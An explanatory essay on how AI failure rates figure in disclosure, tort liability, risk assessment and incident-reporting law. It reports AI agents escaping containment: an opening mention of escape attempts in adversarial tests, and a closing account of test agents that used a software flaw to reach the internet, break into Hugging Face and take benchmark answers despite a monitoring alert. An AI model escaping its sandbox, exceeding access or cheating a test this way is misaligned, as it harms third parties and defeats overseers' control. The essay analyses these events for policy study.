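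Someone who saw only the 1.5% escape rate in Claude Opus 5.5's system card might assume it applies to everything the model does, when it came from adversarial tests. The rate also counts attempts, so it doesn't show how many succeeded or what damage they could have done.

Readers also can't tell how uncertain a percentage is without the number of runs. Three attempts in 200 runs and 300 attempts in 20,000 are both 1.5%, but the first is compatible with a true rate between about 0.3% and 4.3%, and the second with a rate between 1.3% and 1.7%. Anthropic gave both numbers for Claude Mythos 5's hacking exercise, nine bad runs out of 43, so readers could calculate that the rate in such runs might be anything from about 11% to 35%.

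OpenAI's estimates of distressed ChatGPT users came with more of the information readers need: the unit (active users in a week), the signs counted as distress and a warning about measurement error. But they did not show how often the chatbot responded badly.

### What investors learn

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined over 30,000 filings in which more than 7,000 companies listed on American stock exchanges described their risks to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The share that mentioned AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, although many of the passages were generic or gave little detail about how the company was reducing the risk.

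To find out whether filings also mention actual failures, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, started with 1,389 cases from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026. They could match 307 of them to 21 companies that file domestic reports with the SEC. Alphabet and Meta accounted for more than half. For each incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and special reports for the following 12 months:

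| Most specific mention in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language was often only loosely relevant. In 84 of the 278 cases, it covered both the technology and the kind of harm involved, and in the other 194 it covered only one of the two.

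Companies mostly mentioned incidents in their filings when those incidents cost a lot of money or led to legal proceedings. The property company Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for winding down its business of buying and reselling homes with the help of an algorithm. General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its driverless-car company. Companies did not specifically mention any of the 57 incidents involving errors by generative AI.

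A poor search is unlikely to explain the result. Chincholikar and Chawla chose 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents at random, read all the relevant filings in full and found no mention that their search had missed. By the same reasoning as for a clean safety test, up to about 7% of such incidents could still have a mention that the search missed. Changing the period to 6, 18 or 24 months made almost no difference to the result.

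The companies did not necessarily break the law. They have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and no general American rule required them to report AI incidents during those years. A chatbot's false answer may harm somebody without affecting Alphabet's profits. The sample also omits failures that never became public and 243 cases involving private companies. An incident missing from the filings may have appeared in a press release or on the company's website.

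Even if companies disclosed all of these incidents, investors could not calculate a rate without knowing how often people used each system. The language about risk does not help them either, because a statement like "Our AI systems may cause harm" is equally true of a company with one failure a year and a company with 10,000.

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) argues that the SEC should define which AI incidents are important enough to disclose. Its examples include systematic model failures, major outages and errors that require companies to compensate or assist many customers. This would make filings more specific, but a list of large events could leave out frequent small ones. The invented company loses $500,000 a month in ten separate failures, and it might not have to disclose any of them.

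### Alarm, false comfort and routine publication

Companies have an understandable reason to keep their incident rates private, because publishing them could reward companies for not looking for failures. Suppose two companies each have ten serious failures a month, but one detects all ten and the other detects five. If both publish what they know, the more careful company looks twice as dangerous. Publishing how many runs each company checked, and how it checked them, would reduce this problem, although many customers would probably still compare only the rates.

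Published rates may also frighten people about small risks, but people already form impressions of rare dangers without official figures. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) found that people overestimated the frequency of rare causes of death, underestimated that of common ones, and exaggerated some specific causes regardless of their frequency. If the public hears about AI failures mainly through dramatic news stories, companies are unlikely to prevent alarm by withholding their rates.

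False comfort is the more serious concern, because a company can choose the unit it reports in. It will prefer "one in a million runs", while its critics will prefer "ten a month". Officials at L'Aquila also ended up in court over reassurance. Agreeing on a fixed format before anyone knows the results would prevent both sides from picking the more convenient number. The format should give the rate per run and the total, define "serious" and show the uncertainty.

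Regular publication also lets people learn what is normal. Japan's advisory made sense only in comparison with the ordinary chance of one in 1,000 a week. Without a similar baseline, customers who learn of ten AI failures in a month cannot tell whether that is unusual. The experiments with weather forecasts support giving people the odds, but they involved familiar dangers and mostly much larger probabilities. Companies should therefore test their wording on customers before relying on it.

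Publishing failure counts too often would cause false alarms. If failures held steady at an average of ten a month, about one month in 12 would still have 15 or more by chance. Roughly once a year, newspapers could report that failures had jumped by at least half, even though the system was no more dangerous. A quarterly figure with a range would cause fewer false alarms, but the company would still need to warn customers immediately about any flaw that put them at risk.

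## What courts make of a known rate

A customer who has lost a database can cite the company's published failure rate as evidence that it knew such losses would happen. The company can reply that it could not have known that this customer would be affected. The best-known trial over a danger that experts could estimate but not predict followed the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila.

### The L'Aquila trial

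By late March 2009, after months of small earthquakes, a local laboratory technician was predicting a large one from measurements of radon gas, and hundreds of people were sleeping outdoors. After a magnitude 4.1 earthquake on March 30, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, Guido Bertolaso, ordered a commission of experts to meet the next day. Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed* reports that the experts concluded that the small earthquakes did not make a major one more likely and that nobody needed to act. According to Science Chronicle (2016), however, they did say a major earthquake was possible, though never that it was certain.

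A few hours before the meeting, Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, recorded a television interview that aired after the meeting. He said scientists had told him there was no danger, because the small earthquakes were discharging energy, and he recommended a glass of wine. *Lessons Learned from L'Aquila Trial for Scientists' Communication* (2017), a conference paper on the case, notes that the next morning at least two television stations and a newspaper presented his remarks as the scientists' own.

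The reassurance was also physically wrong. A magnitude 6.3 earthquake releases about as much energy as 2,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4.1, so the small earthquakes could not have used up the energy for a large one.

The earthquake struck six days after the meeting. Prosecutors charged the six experts and De Bernardinis with manslaughter over 29 of the more than 300 deaths. They argued that these 29 people would have gone outside that night if the authorities had not reassured them. In October 2012, Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutors had asked for.

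On November 10, 2014, an appeal court cleared the six experts. Their lawyers had argued that nobody had proved a link between the meeting and what residents did, and that the experts were not responsible for De Bernardinis's statements, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. The court upheld De Bernardinis's conviction for 13 of the deaths, acquitted him over the other 16 and cut his sentence to two years. Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, ended the case on November 20, 2015. It confirmed the six acquittals, according to *Verdict of the Supreme Court* from INGV, Italy's geophysics institute. It also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, as Cartlidge (2015) reported in *Italy's supreme court clears L'Aquila earthquake scientists for good*.

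### What the courts punished

Billi faulted the seven for failing to analyse the threat properly, and wrote that he had not convicted anyone for failing to predict the earthquake. But one of his reasons makes that distinction less clear. Science Chronicle reports that he criticised them for ignoring a 1995 paper that described a major earthquake at L'Aquila by 2015 as certain. Twenty years contain about 1,040 weeks, so even if the paper was right, the chance of the earthquake falling in any particular week was only about one in 1,000. The forecast was a reason to strengthen buildings, but it was almost no help in judging whether the earthquake would come in the first week of April 2009.

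The higher courts found that De Bernardinis's interview was the defendants' only bad communication. They therefore upheld only his conviction, for telling people that there was no danger when the most anyone could say was that the danger was small.

David Ropeik, a writer on risk, had read even the first verdict this way. In Scientific American's *The L Aquila Verdict*, he argued that the case was about the experts' failure to communicate. They had left town without speaking to the public and let an official describe their discussion. Ropeik quotes Vincenzo Vittorini, who lost his wife and daughter and later led a victims' group. Vittorini accepted that nobody could have predicted the earthquake and that evacuation was not an option, but he had wanted clearer information so that people could make their own choices.

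Maria Brumm disagreed in *Why the L’Aquila Case is NOT about Risk Communication*, written after the 2012 verdict. The case concerned the deaths of frightened people who might have slept outside but stayed in bed. Brumm thinks staying in bed was sensible because the chance of a large earthquake on any one night was tiny, and that even a perfect explanation of the science would have led people to the same decision. If better communication would not have saved them, she argues, the court must have been punishing the scientists because the unlikely event happened.

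Brumm's argument works well for the six experts but is weaker for De Bernardinis, because it assumes that one decision was right for everybody. A night in the car is a small hardship for a family, so under the cost-loss rule those in weak houses had reason to go outside at odds that would not justify evacuating the city. They could make that choice if they heard "unlikely" but not "no danger". Still, a court can only guess how many of the 13 would have gone outside after hearing an accurate forecast.

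### Whether a rate counts as knowledge

In American law, people cause harm intentionally if they want it to happen or know that it is substantially certain to happen. The invented company is 99.995% certain that its agents will destroy somebody's data next month. If that counted as intent, a company could turn accidents into intentional wrongs simply by growing. With 10,000 runs a month instead of 10 million, the same agents would have only a 1% chance of a serious failure each month.

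The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law guide judges, avoids this result in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*. It holds that the rule should apply only when the defendant was substantially certain of harm to a particular victim, or to someone in a small group of potential victims in a localised area. The rule would then not cover a risk spread across the company's thousands of customers.

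Kenneth Simons gives a qualified defence of this distinction in "Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed" (2012). A firm that puts up enough tall buildings can be almost sure that some workers will be hurt, but most people judge it far less harshly than a driver who keeps going when a particular pedestrian is in the way. The firm may have taken every reasonable precaution, and the buildings may be worth the remaining risk, while it is hard to think of anything that would excuse the driver.

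The distinction becomes less clear as a company learns more. Suppose the company's monitor flags five runs, and engineers know from experience that one of the five will destroy a database. The potential victims are then a small group, and letting all five runs continue looks much more like the driver's decision. No fixed number determines when a group is small enough.

Most injury suits do not require intent, however. Negligence requires only that a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm, and a known rate is usually enough to show that. The claimant has to prove that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact event. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh had left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and the resulting explosion burned him badly. Britain's House of Lords allowed his claim because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving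 the lamps there, even though the explosion was not.

By the same reasoning, a company that knows its agents delete ten databases a month cannot escape liability for another deletion by saying that it did not expect that one. It has a better argument when the failure is of a new kind, because knowing that agents sometimes delete files does not obviously make it foreseeable that one will publish malicious software. Much depends on how broadly the court describes the kind of harm, so the injured person's lawyers will describe it broadly ("agents exceeding their permissions") and the company's lawyers will describe it narrowly.

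### Whether the precaution was reasonable

Foreseeing a harm is not enough to make a company negligent, because almost every useful activity hurts somebody eventually. The court also has to decide whether the company should have done more. The judge Learned Hand gave the classic test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. If P is the probability of the accident, L is the loss it would cause and B is the burden of preventing it, the owner is negligent when

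B < PL.

This is the cost-loss rule in legal form, with L including the customers' losses. The invented company would be negligent under this test if it left out its automatic filter, but not if it left out human review of every run.

Hand did not put figures on the barge owner's precautions, and judges and juries rarely can. AI companies, unusually, may have measured P, and sometimes how much a safeguard reduces it. They cannot defend a missing safeguard merely by showing that their competitors lack it too. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court found the owner at fault because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved.

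The formula leaves some victims without compensation. After the company has bought the filter, four customers a month still lose their databases, and a court that applied the formula strictly would hold that the company had behaved reasonably towards them. They could recover only under strict liability, which makes a producer pay for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care.

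### Proving the cause of one injury

A claimant also has to show that the defendant caused this particular injury. In most civil cases the standard is "more likely than not", meaning a probability above 50%. Suppose that 100 people in a million have a breakdown every year, and that the number rises to 140 among a million users of some product. The product causes 40 of those breakdowns, but no one can tell which 40. The chance that the product caused any one user's breakdown is 40 in 140, or 29%, so all 140 lose. If the number rises to 240 instead, the chance is 58% and all 240 win, including the 100 who would have had a breakdown anyway. The threshold is a doubling of the risk, which some American courts have used as a test in cases about drugs and chemicals.

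Even a 58% probability may not be enough to prove a claim if it comes only from a rate. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a woman said that a bus had forced her off the road at night in Massachusetts. Only one company had a licence to run buses on that street, but the court held that the odds were not enough without direct evidence that the bus belonged to the company. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) examines a simplified version of the case. Courts will accept testimony from a 70% reliable witness who recognised the bus as a Blue Bus Company bus, but not evidence that the company owns 70% of the buses in town, although the chance of error is the same.

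Their explanation is that the witness's evidence depends on what happened. If the bus had belonged to someone else, she would probably have said so, but Blue Bus's share of the traffic would have been the same. This also affects incentives, because if the share alone decided cases, Blue Bus would pay for every unidentified accident however carefully its drivers drove.

Courts and legislators have sometimes relaxed the standard where it would defeat nearly every claim. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff blamed her tumour on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES, and after so many years she could not tell which one had supplied her mother. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a share of the damages equal to its share of sales, unless it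 could prove that it had not made the DES her mother took.

The Netherlands went further after gas extraction in the province of Groningen set off earthquakes. Thousands of homeowners found cracks in their walls, but houses also crack because of age or soft soil. Since the end of 2016, Dutch law has presumed that gas extraction caused any physical damage to buildings there that it could reasonably have caused, so the operator has to prove another cause.

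These approaches give very different results for the imaginary product. The table shows how many full claims' worth of damages the company would pay:

| Rule | 140 breakdowns, 40 due to the product | 240 breakdowns, 140 due to the product |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | 0 | 240 |
| Payment in proportion to the chance of causation | 40 | 140 |
| Presumption that the company cannot rebut | 140 | 240 |

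Only proportional payment makes the company pay for exactly the harm it causes, but it gives each injured user just a fraction of their loss and gives the same fraction to people the product never hurt. *Sindell* divides damages in a similar way, but only among companies, and the plaintiff still has to prove that the drug caused her illness. The Groningen presumption protects everyone with a genuine claim, but it also makes the company pay for some cracks it didn't cause.

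Causation will be easy to prove for many failures by AI agents, because logs record, for example, which agent deleted a database. It is much harder to prove when the injury is psychological.

### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint*, from October 2025, makes allegations about what OpenAI knew of its users in general and what it knew of Adam in particular. A court has not yet tested these allegations.

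The Raines use several company-wide figures:

| Figure | What the Raines argue from it | Weakness as proof of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Internal data showing a sharp rise in mental health crises | OpenAI knew that its loosened safeguards were failing | The Raines allege this "on information and belief" and give no numbers |
| GPT-4o's score on a self-harm test, 100% with single prompts but 73.5% in longer conversations | OpenAI's original tests hid the danger | OpenAI published the lower score four months after Adam's death |
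| About 1,500 people a week who probably discussed suicide with ChatGPT and then died, an estimate by the company's chief executive, Sam Altman | OpenAI accepts that there is an epidemic | Altman gave the estimate five months after the death |

The Raines plead statistics as evidence of OpenAI's knowledge, but the two that give numbers both date from after the death. Altman's estimate also doesn't show that ChatGPT harms users. He started from about 15,000 suicides a week worldwide and assumed that a tenth of those people used ChatGPT, so the result would be the same if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Like the company's later estimates of user distress, it does show that OpenAI should expect suicidal users.

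The allegations about Adam himself are stronger. According to the Raines, OpenAI's automated system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April, and ChatGPT's memory recorded that he was 16. The Raines cite OpenAI's claim of up to 99.8% accuracy, but a system that wrongly flagged even 0.2% of harmless messages would raise two million false alarms per billion, so a single flag would mean little. Hundreds of flags on one account are much harder to explain as errors. However, the same system gave his last photograph, which showed preparations for his suicide, a risk score of 0%.

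If these allegations are true, OpenAI's computers held far more information than a base rate. How Simons's distinction applies would then depend on whether a company knows what its software has recorded when no employee has read it.

The Raines' argument about precautions resembles Hand's. ChatGPT once refused to discuss self-harm. They allege that OpenAI removed that rule in May 2024 and relaxed its instructions again in February 2025, but went on refusing requests for copyrighted text, so keeping the self-harm refusal would have been almost no burden. However, B also has to include the harm that refusals do, because some suicidal people may benefit from a conversation and could be left worse off if a chatbot ends it abruptly. A court would need to compare the harm refusals prevent with the harm they cause, and a count of deaths among users doesn't measure either.

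OpenAI told the court in November 2025 that it had not caused the death. Its lawyers argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT, that he had thought about suicide for years before using it, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The Raines' own complaint quotes a message in which he said he had been suicidal since he was about 11. This history raises the chance that he would have died anyway, but does not prove it. The record of what ChatGPT told him will probably matter more than any rate, because it is evidence about one person, like the testimony of the witness who saw the bus.

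Other plaintiffs rely more openly on statistical knowledge. In an *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), Jacob Lee Irwin of Wisconsin alleges that OpenAI and Altman knew ChatGPT would cause "some users" to suffer depression and psychosis and released it without a warning. The Restatement's limit would make this hard to treat as intentional harm. The allegation fits more naturally with a failure-to-warn claim, which requires only that the company knew of the danger, not who would suffer from it.

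Courts have issued few rulings so far. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a similar suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed and treated its app as a product for that purpose. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, and the parties later settled, so no court decided whether they were.

### The states' suits

State governments can avoid much of the difficulty over causation by suing for deception, because they generally have to prove that the company misled people, but not that ChatGPT caused any particular death. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026, and Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits on October 14. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the eight accuse the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's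 safety and failing to adequately disclose known risks. They are seeking penalties, damages and court orders to change the product.

That makes failure rates relevant, since a claim that a product is safe is about the product as a whole. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes several from outside studies. One found errors in about 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news. Another, by the psychiatrist Andrew Clark, found that chatbots supported a depressed teenager's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month "90% of the time". But Clark tested ten chatbots, so the figure means that nine of the ten supported the plan, not that ChatGPT would do so 90% of the time.

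The size of the penalty could depend as much on how a court counts violations as on how often ChatGPT fails. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. If a judge counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum would be $10 billion, but if the judge counted one for each misleading advertisement, it might be a few hundred thousand dollars.

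OpenAI has denied wrongdoing in similar cases. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes the company's reply to the states, which pointed to its parental controls and protections for teenagers and added that "no system can be perfect". That last point is true, and it would be a good defence to a claim that OpenAI should have prevented every failure, but it does not answer the charge that the company's public statements understated the risk. De Bernardinis's conviction was upheld for a similar reason, although he faced a criminal charge under a different legal system.

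### Europe's new presumptions

European Union countries have until December 9, 2026 to bring a new Product Liability Directive into national law. It covers software, including AI, and makes producers strictly liable, so an injured person need not prove what the company knew. The person does have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes each of the two harder steps easier:

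| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| The product was defective | The company fails to disclose relevant evidence, breaks a mandatory safety rule, or sells a product that obviously malfunctions in normal use |
| The defect caused the damage | The product was defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect |
| Either or both | Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely |

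The company can rebut all of these. They resemble the Groningen presumption, but the claimant has to establish more before they apply.

A failure rate alone can sometimes prove that a product is defective. In 2015, in a case against the medical device maker Boston Scientific, the EU's Court of Justice held that when a group of pacemakers or implanted defibrillators has an abnormally high risk of failure, a court can treat every device in the group as defective without proof that a particular one is faulty. The same reasoning might apply to copies of an AI model, which are more alike than pacemakers. But the court stressed how much patients depend on their implants, and a chatbot that fails once in a million conversations is unlikely to be found defective on the same basis.

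The directive applies only to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It covers medically recognised psychological harm, but not the loss of data used for professional purposes. The invented company's business customers would still have to rely on their contracts or on national law.

### Reasons not to measure

A company may prefer not to know its AI's incident rate if that rate can become evidence against it. On the day the Raines first sued OpenAI, the company published a blog post admitting that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The Raines' amended complaint presents the post as proof that OpenAI had known of the flaw and hidden it.

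Experiments with mock jurors suggest the worry is realistic. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), W. Kip Viscusi found that people tended to punish companies for comparing the cost of a safety improvement with the lives it would save. Companies that had put a higher value on a life, and so had more reason to spend on safety, could face larger penalties, apparently because jurors used that value as a starting point for setting the penalty.

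Ignorance is only a partial defence, though. American courts hold manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and expect them to test their products, as a federal appeal court ruled in *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case. Under the European directive, a producer can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, but this defence fails if the science of the time made the defect discoverable, even if the company didn't know about it. Measuring mainly increases the risk of punitive damages. In California these require proof of malice, fraud or oppression, and a conscious disregard for safety can count as malice. A company that has measured a danger and done nothing about it is far more exposed to that charge than one that never measured it.

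Suppose the invented company has not measured its failures. Its 120 failures a year cost customers $6 million, of which it pays a fifth in damages. A study costing $100,000 would reveal the rate and lead the company to buy the filter, for $240,000 a year, and prevent 72 of the failures. But customers' lawyers could then obtain the study, which might double the share of losses the company has to pay:

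| | Company's yearly cost if it does not measure | If it measures and buys the filter |
|---|---|---|
| It pays 20% of losses either way | $1.2 million | $820,000 |
| The study doubles its share to 40% | $1.2 million | $1.3 million |
| It always pays 100% of losses | $6 million | $2.74 million |

In the second row, the company saves money by not measuring, although measuring would cost $340,000 and spare its customers $3.6 million. The third row does not have this problem. Liability discourages measurement here because the company usually avoids being held liable, and the study makes that less likely.

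It is unclear how often companies behave like this. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that since the AI Incident Database began collecting official responses, only 5.8% of new incidents have received one from those allegedly responsible. Fear of lawsuits would explain the low response rate, but so would indifference, and companies can measure failures without discussing them in public.

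Kierans and colleagues argue that careful records protect responsible companies by showing that they took reasonable care. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good documentation can substantially reduce liability. This is plausible for a company that finds a problem and fixes it, but less reassuring for one that finds a problem it cannot fix cheaply. Nuclear operators' licences also leave them little choice about keeping records.

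### Safe harbours and insurance

One remedy is to keep certain safety work out of court. American judges already do not let plaintiffs use repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, so that companies are not afraid to make them. This protection often does not cover the investigation that led to the repair. Aviation law goes further and bars the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash from suits for damages. An AI law could protect failure-rate studies similarly. Companies might label embarrassing documents as safety studies to shield them, so claimants should still be able to obtain the underlying logs and prove the facts themselves.

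A broader safe harbour would protect the company from liability as well as protecting its documents. In 2025, US Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed giving AI developers immunity from some suits over professional use of their products if they published details of their models. Kierans and colleagues favour capping liability for developers whose safety practices a federal body has certified. They base this on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps liability for American nuclear accidents. As they acknowledge, the harm can still exceed the cap. Losses above it fall on victims or taxpayers, and the company has less reason to prevent them. A cap low enough to matter in ordinary cases would also move the company away from the third row of the table, where it gains most from measuring.

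Insurance can instead encourage companies to measure their failure rates. An insurer needs the rate to set a price, so it can charge more to a company that has not measured it, or refuse to cover that company. The higher premium is due every year, whether or not anybody sues. But this works only if the company expects to pay for most of the damage it causes, because otherwise it has little reason to buy insurance. For ordinary failures, the most promising combination is therefore full liability for losses and narrow protection for the studies that measure them. A company would pay for every database its agents destroyed, but a jury could not punish it merely for measuring how often that happened.

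## How safety rules and reporting laws use rates

Courts mostly act after somebody has been hurt. A regulator can act earlier, by limiting how often something may go wrong and making companies show in advance that they meet the limit. It can also require companies to respond after a particular event, for example by filing a report within 15 days. Nuclear regulators do both, while the main AI laws rely almost entirely on responses to events.

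### A limit on core damage

Core damage in a nuclear reactor means that the fuel overheats and begins to melt. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wants this to happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). International guidance sets the same target for existing plants and one ten times stricter for new plants. The NRC uses its figure as a benchmark for decisions, not as a legal limit. The figure supports a 1986 goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risks of accidental death and of death from cancer.

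Nobody can practically check the target by waiting to see how often core damage occurs. By the same calculation as for a safety test with no failures, it would take about 30,000 reactor-years without core damage to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 per reactor-year. America's roughly 95 reactors would need more than 300 years to accumulate that much operating time.

Engineers therefore calculate the rate by probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, work out which safety systems would have to fail next, multiply the probabilities along each path, and add up the results to get the plant's rate. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 25 years. It has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50, and in one case in ten nobody restores power before the core overheats. If the generators fail independently,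 both fail one time in 2,500, and this path leads to core damage about once in 625,000 years. But if one generator failure in 20 has a cause that disables both, such as bad fuel, the chance of losing both rises to about 0.14%, and the path leads to core damage about once in 180,000 years.

The method works because the parts fail far more often than the whole. Staff start the backup generators regularly, so they soon learn how often one fails.

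The NRC also analyzes near misses by calculating the chance that a real event at a plant would have gone on to damage the core. An event counts as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in 1,000. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining in place. No accident followed, but the NRC put the chance of core damage at about six in 1,000. Inspectors similarly grade faults by how much each one raises the plant's yearly chance of core damage, and a worse grade brings closer supervision.

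The worldwide accident record is a rough check on the target. Accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged five reactor cores in about 20,000 reactor-years. At the target rate, the expected number of damaged cores is two. If all five cores had failed independently, the chance of five or more would be only 5%. But one tsunami caused three of the five failures, and the chance of three or more separate accidents is 32%. The record is therefore compatible with the target, but also with a rate several times higher.

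### Risk figures for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI developers and regulators use the same approach. An assessor starts from what the system can do, what it knows and what it has access to, then traces how each could lead to harm in society. For each path, the assessor estimates how likely and how severe the harm is and records the evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

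Because AI has so little accident history, assessors estimate probabilities as ranges, typically spanning a factor of ten. These ranges widen quickly when multiplied. If an accident requires three steps and the estimate for each spans a factor of ten, the lowest and highest results differ by a factor of 1,000. A regulator whose limit fell within that range could not tell whether the system had passed.

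Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that engineers cannot divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can with a power network. Unlike a backup generator, an AI system can also find new ways to fail by itself, including ways around the safety plan. They compare assessing an AI system to assessing a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

Banerjee and Raju propose a framework, CENTRY, that would apply a limit while the system is in use. They define risk as expected harm, which for the invented company is its expected monthly loss.

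An organisation first checks that the intended use is legal, then sets a risk budget, which is the maximum expected harm it will accept. It divides this budget among the system's data, hardware and model, and the expected harm from each must stay within its share.

Suppose the invented company sets a total budget of $300,000 a month for expected losses. Its expected loss is $500,000 without the automatic filter and $200,000 with it, so the filter brings it within budget. If use then doubles, the expected loss rises to $400,000 and the company is over budget. A limit on the failure rate per run would not have been exceeded, because no single run has become more dangerous.

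Unlike the invented company, real developers often do not know their failure rate. CENTRY is meant for risks that nobody can observe directly. It predicts the system's next interaction, measures how surprising the actual one is, updates its estimate of the risk from each component, and adjusts any component whose estimated risk is too high.

Banerjee and Raju illustrate this with an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about combining medicines. CENTRY gives a cautious answer a 96% chance and a confident answer without sources a 4% chance. The assistant gives the confident one. Its surprise score is −ln(0.04), or 3.2, which is above the alert level of 2.5. The ratings then decide what happens:

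| Component | Risk rating | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.977 | 0.3 | Disable an unreliable source and require two approved sources to agree |
| Hardware | 0.011 | 0.2 | None |
| Model | 0.036 | 0.2 | None |

CENTRY predicts that the response will cut the data rating to 0.02. Banerjee and Raju chose all these numbers to illustrate the method, so the example doesn't show how well the method works.

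A rating in the example is the probability that a hidden risk score is above zero, which is different from expected harm. To connect the two, Banerjee and Raju prove that the chance of exceeding the real budget is at most

η + α,

where η is the chance that the risk is over budget while the rating looks acceptable, and α is the chance that the rating is over its threshold. Estimating η requires cases in which somebody knows the true risk, and for rare catastrophes there are hardly any. The probabilities also have to be very small. To keep all three components within budget for 1,000 steps with 95% confidence, adding up the chances in this way allows each component about a one-in-60,000 chance of a violation at each step.

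### Laws that wait for an event

None of the main AI laws sets a maximum failure rate. They require reports of individual incidents:

| Law | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours after determining that one occurred |
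| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk uses such as hiring, once those duties apply | A "serious incident" | 15 days, or 10 for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

A voluntary EU code of practice sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Companies that sign it have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

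Laws in California and New York, and a similar one in Illinois, define a critical safety incident identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The definition has four categories, and three require actual harm. One covers loss of control over a model, and another covers theft of or tampering with its weights, but both apply only if somebody is hurt or killed. The third covers catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no harm, but the model must have deceived its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, and the episode must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

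Any incident at the invented company would fall far below a $1 billion threshold. If each deleted database costs $50,000, its agents would have to delete 20,000 of them in a single incident to reach it.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, an incident involving OpenAI's agents tested these laws. The company was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, and had deliberately switched off the safeguards that normally block such work (OpenAI, 2026). The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they found an unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with approved packages, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, which they inferred might hold the test answers. They took the answers from its production database.

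Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity, and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI announced on July 21 that the agents were its own. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on June 27. Staff traced the alert to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue.

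California officials said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. Arnold and Llerena had explained in July why it might not. Nobody had died or been injured, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. The agents had certainly evaded restrictions, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this from OpenAI or had simply used every available means to solve the task. The test was meant to provoke hacking, but not an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was a materially higher risk of catastrophe, because the breach was so far from causing mass injury.

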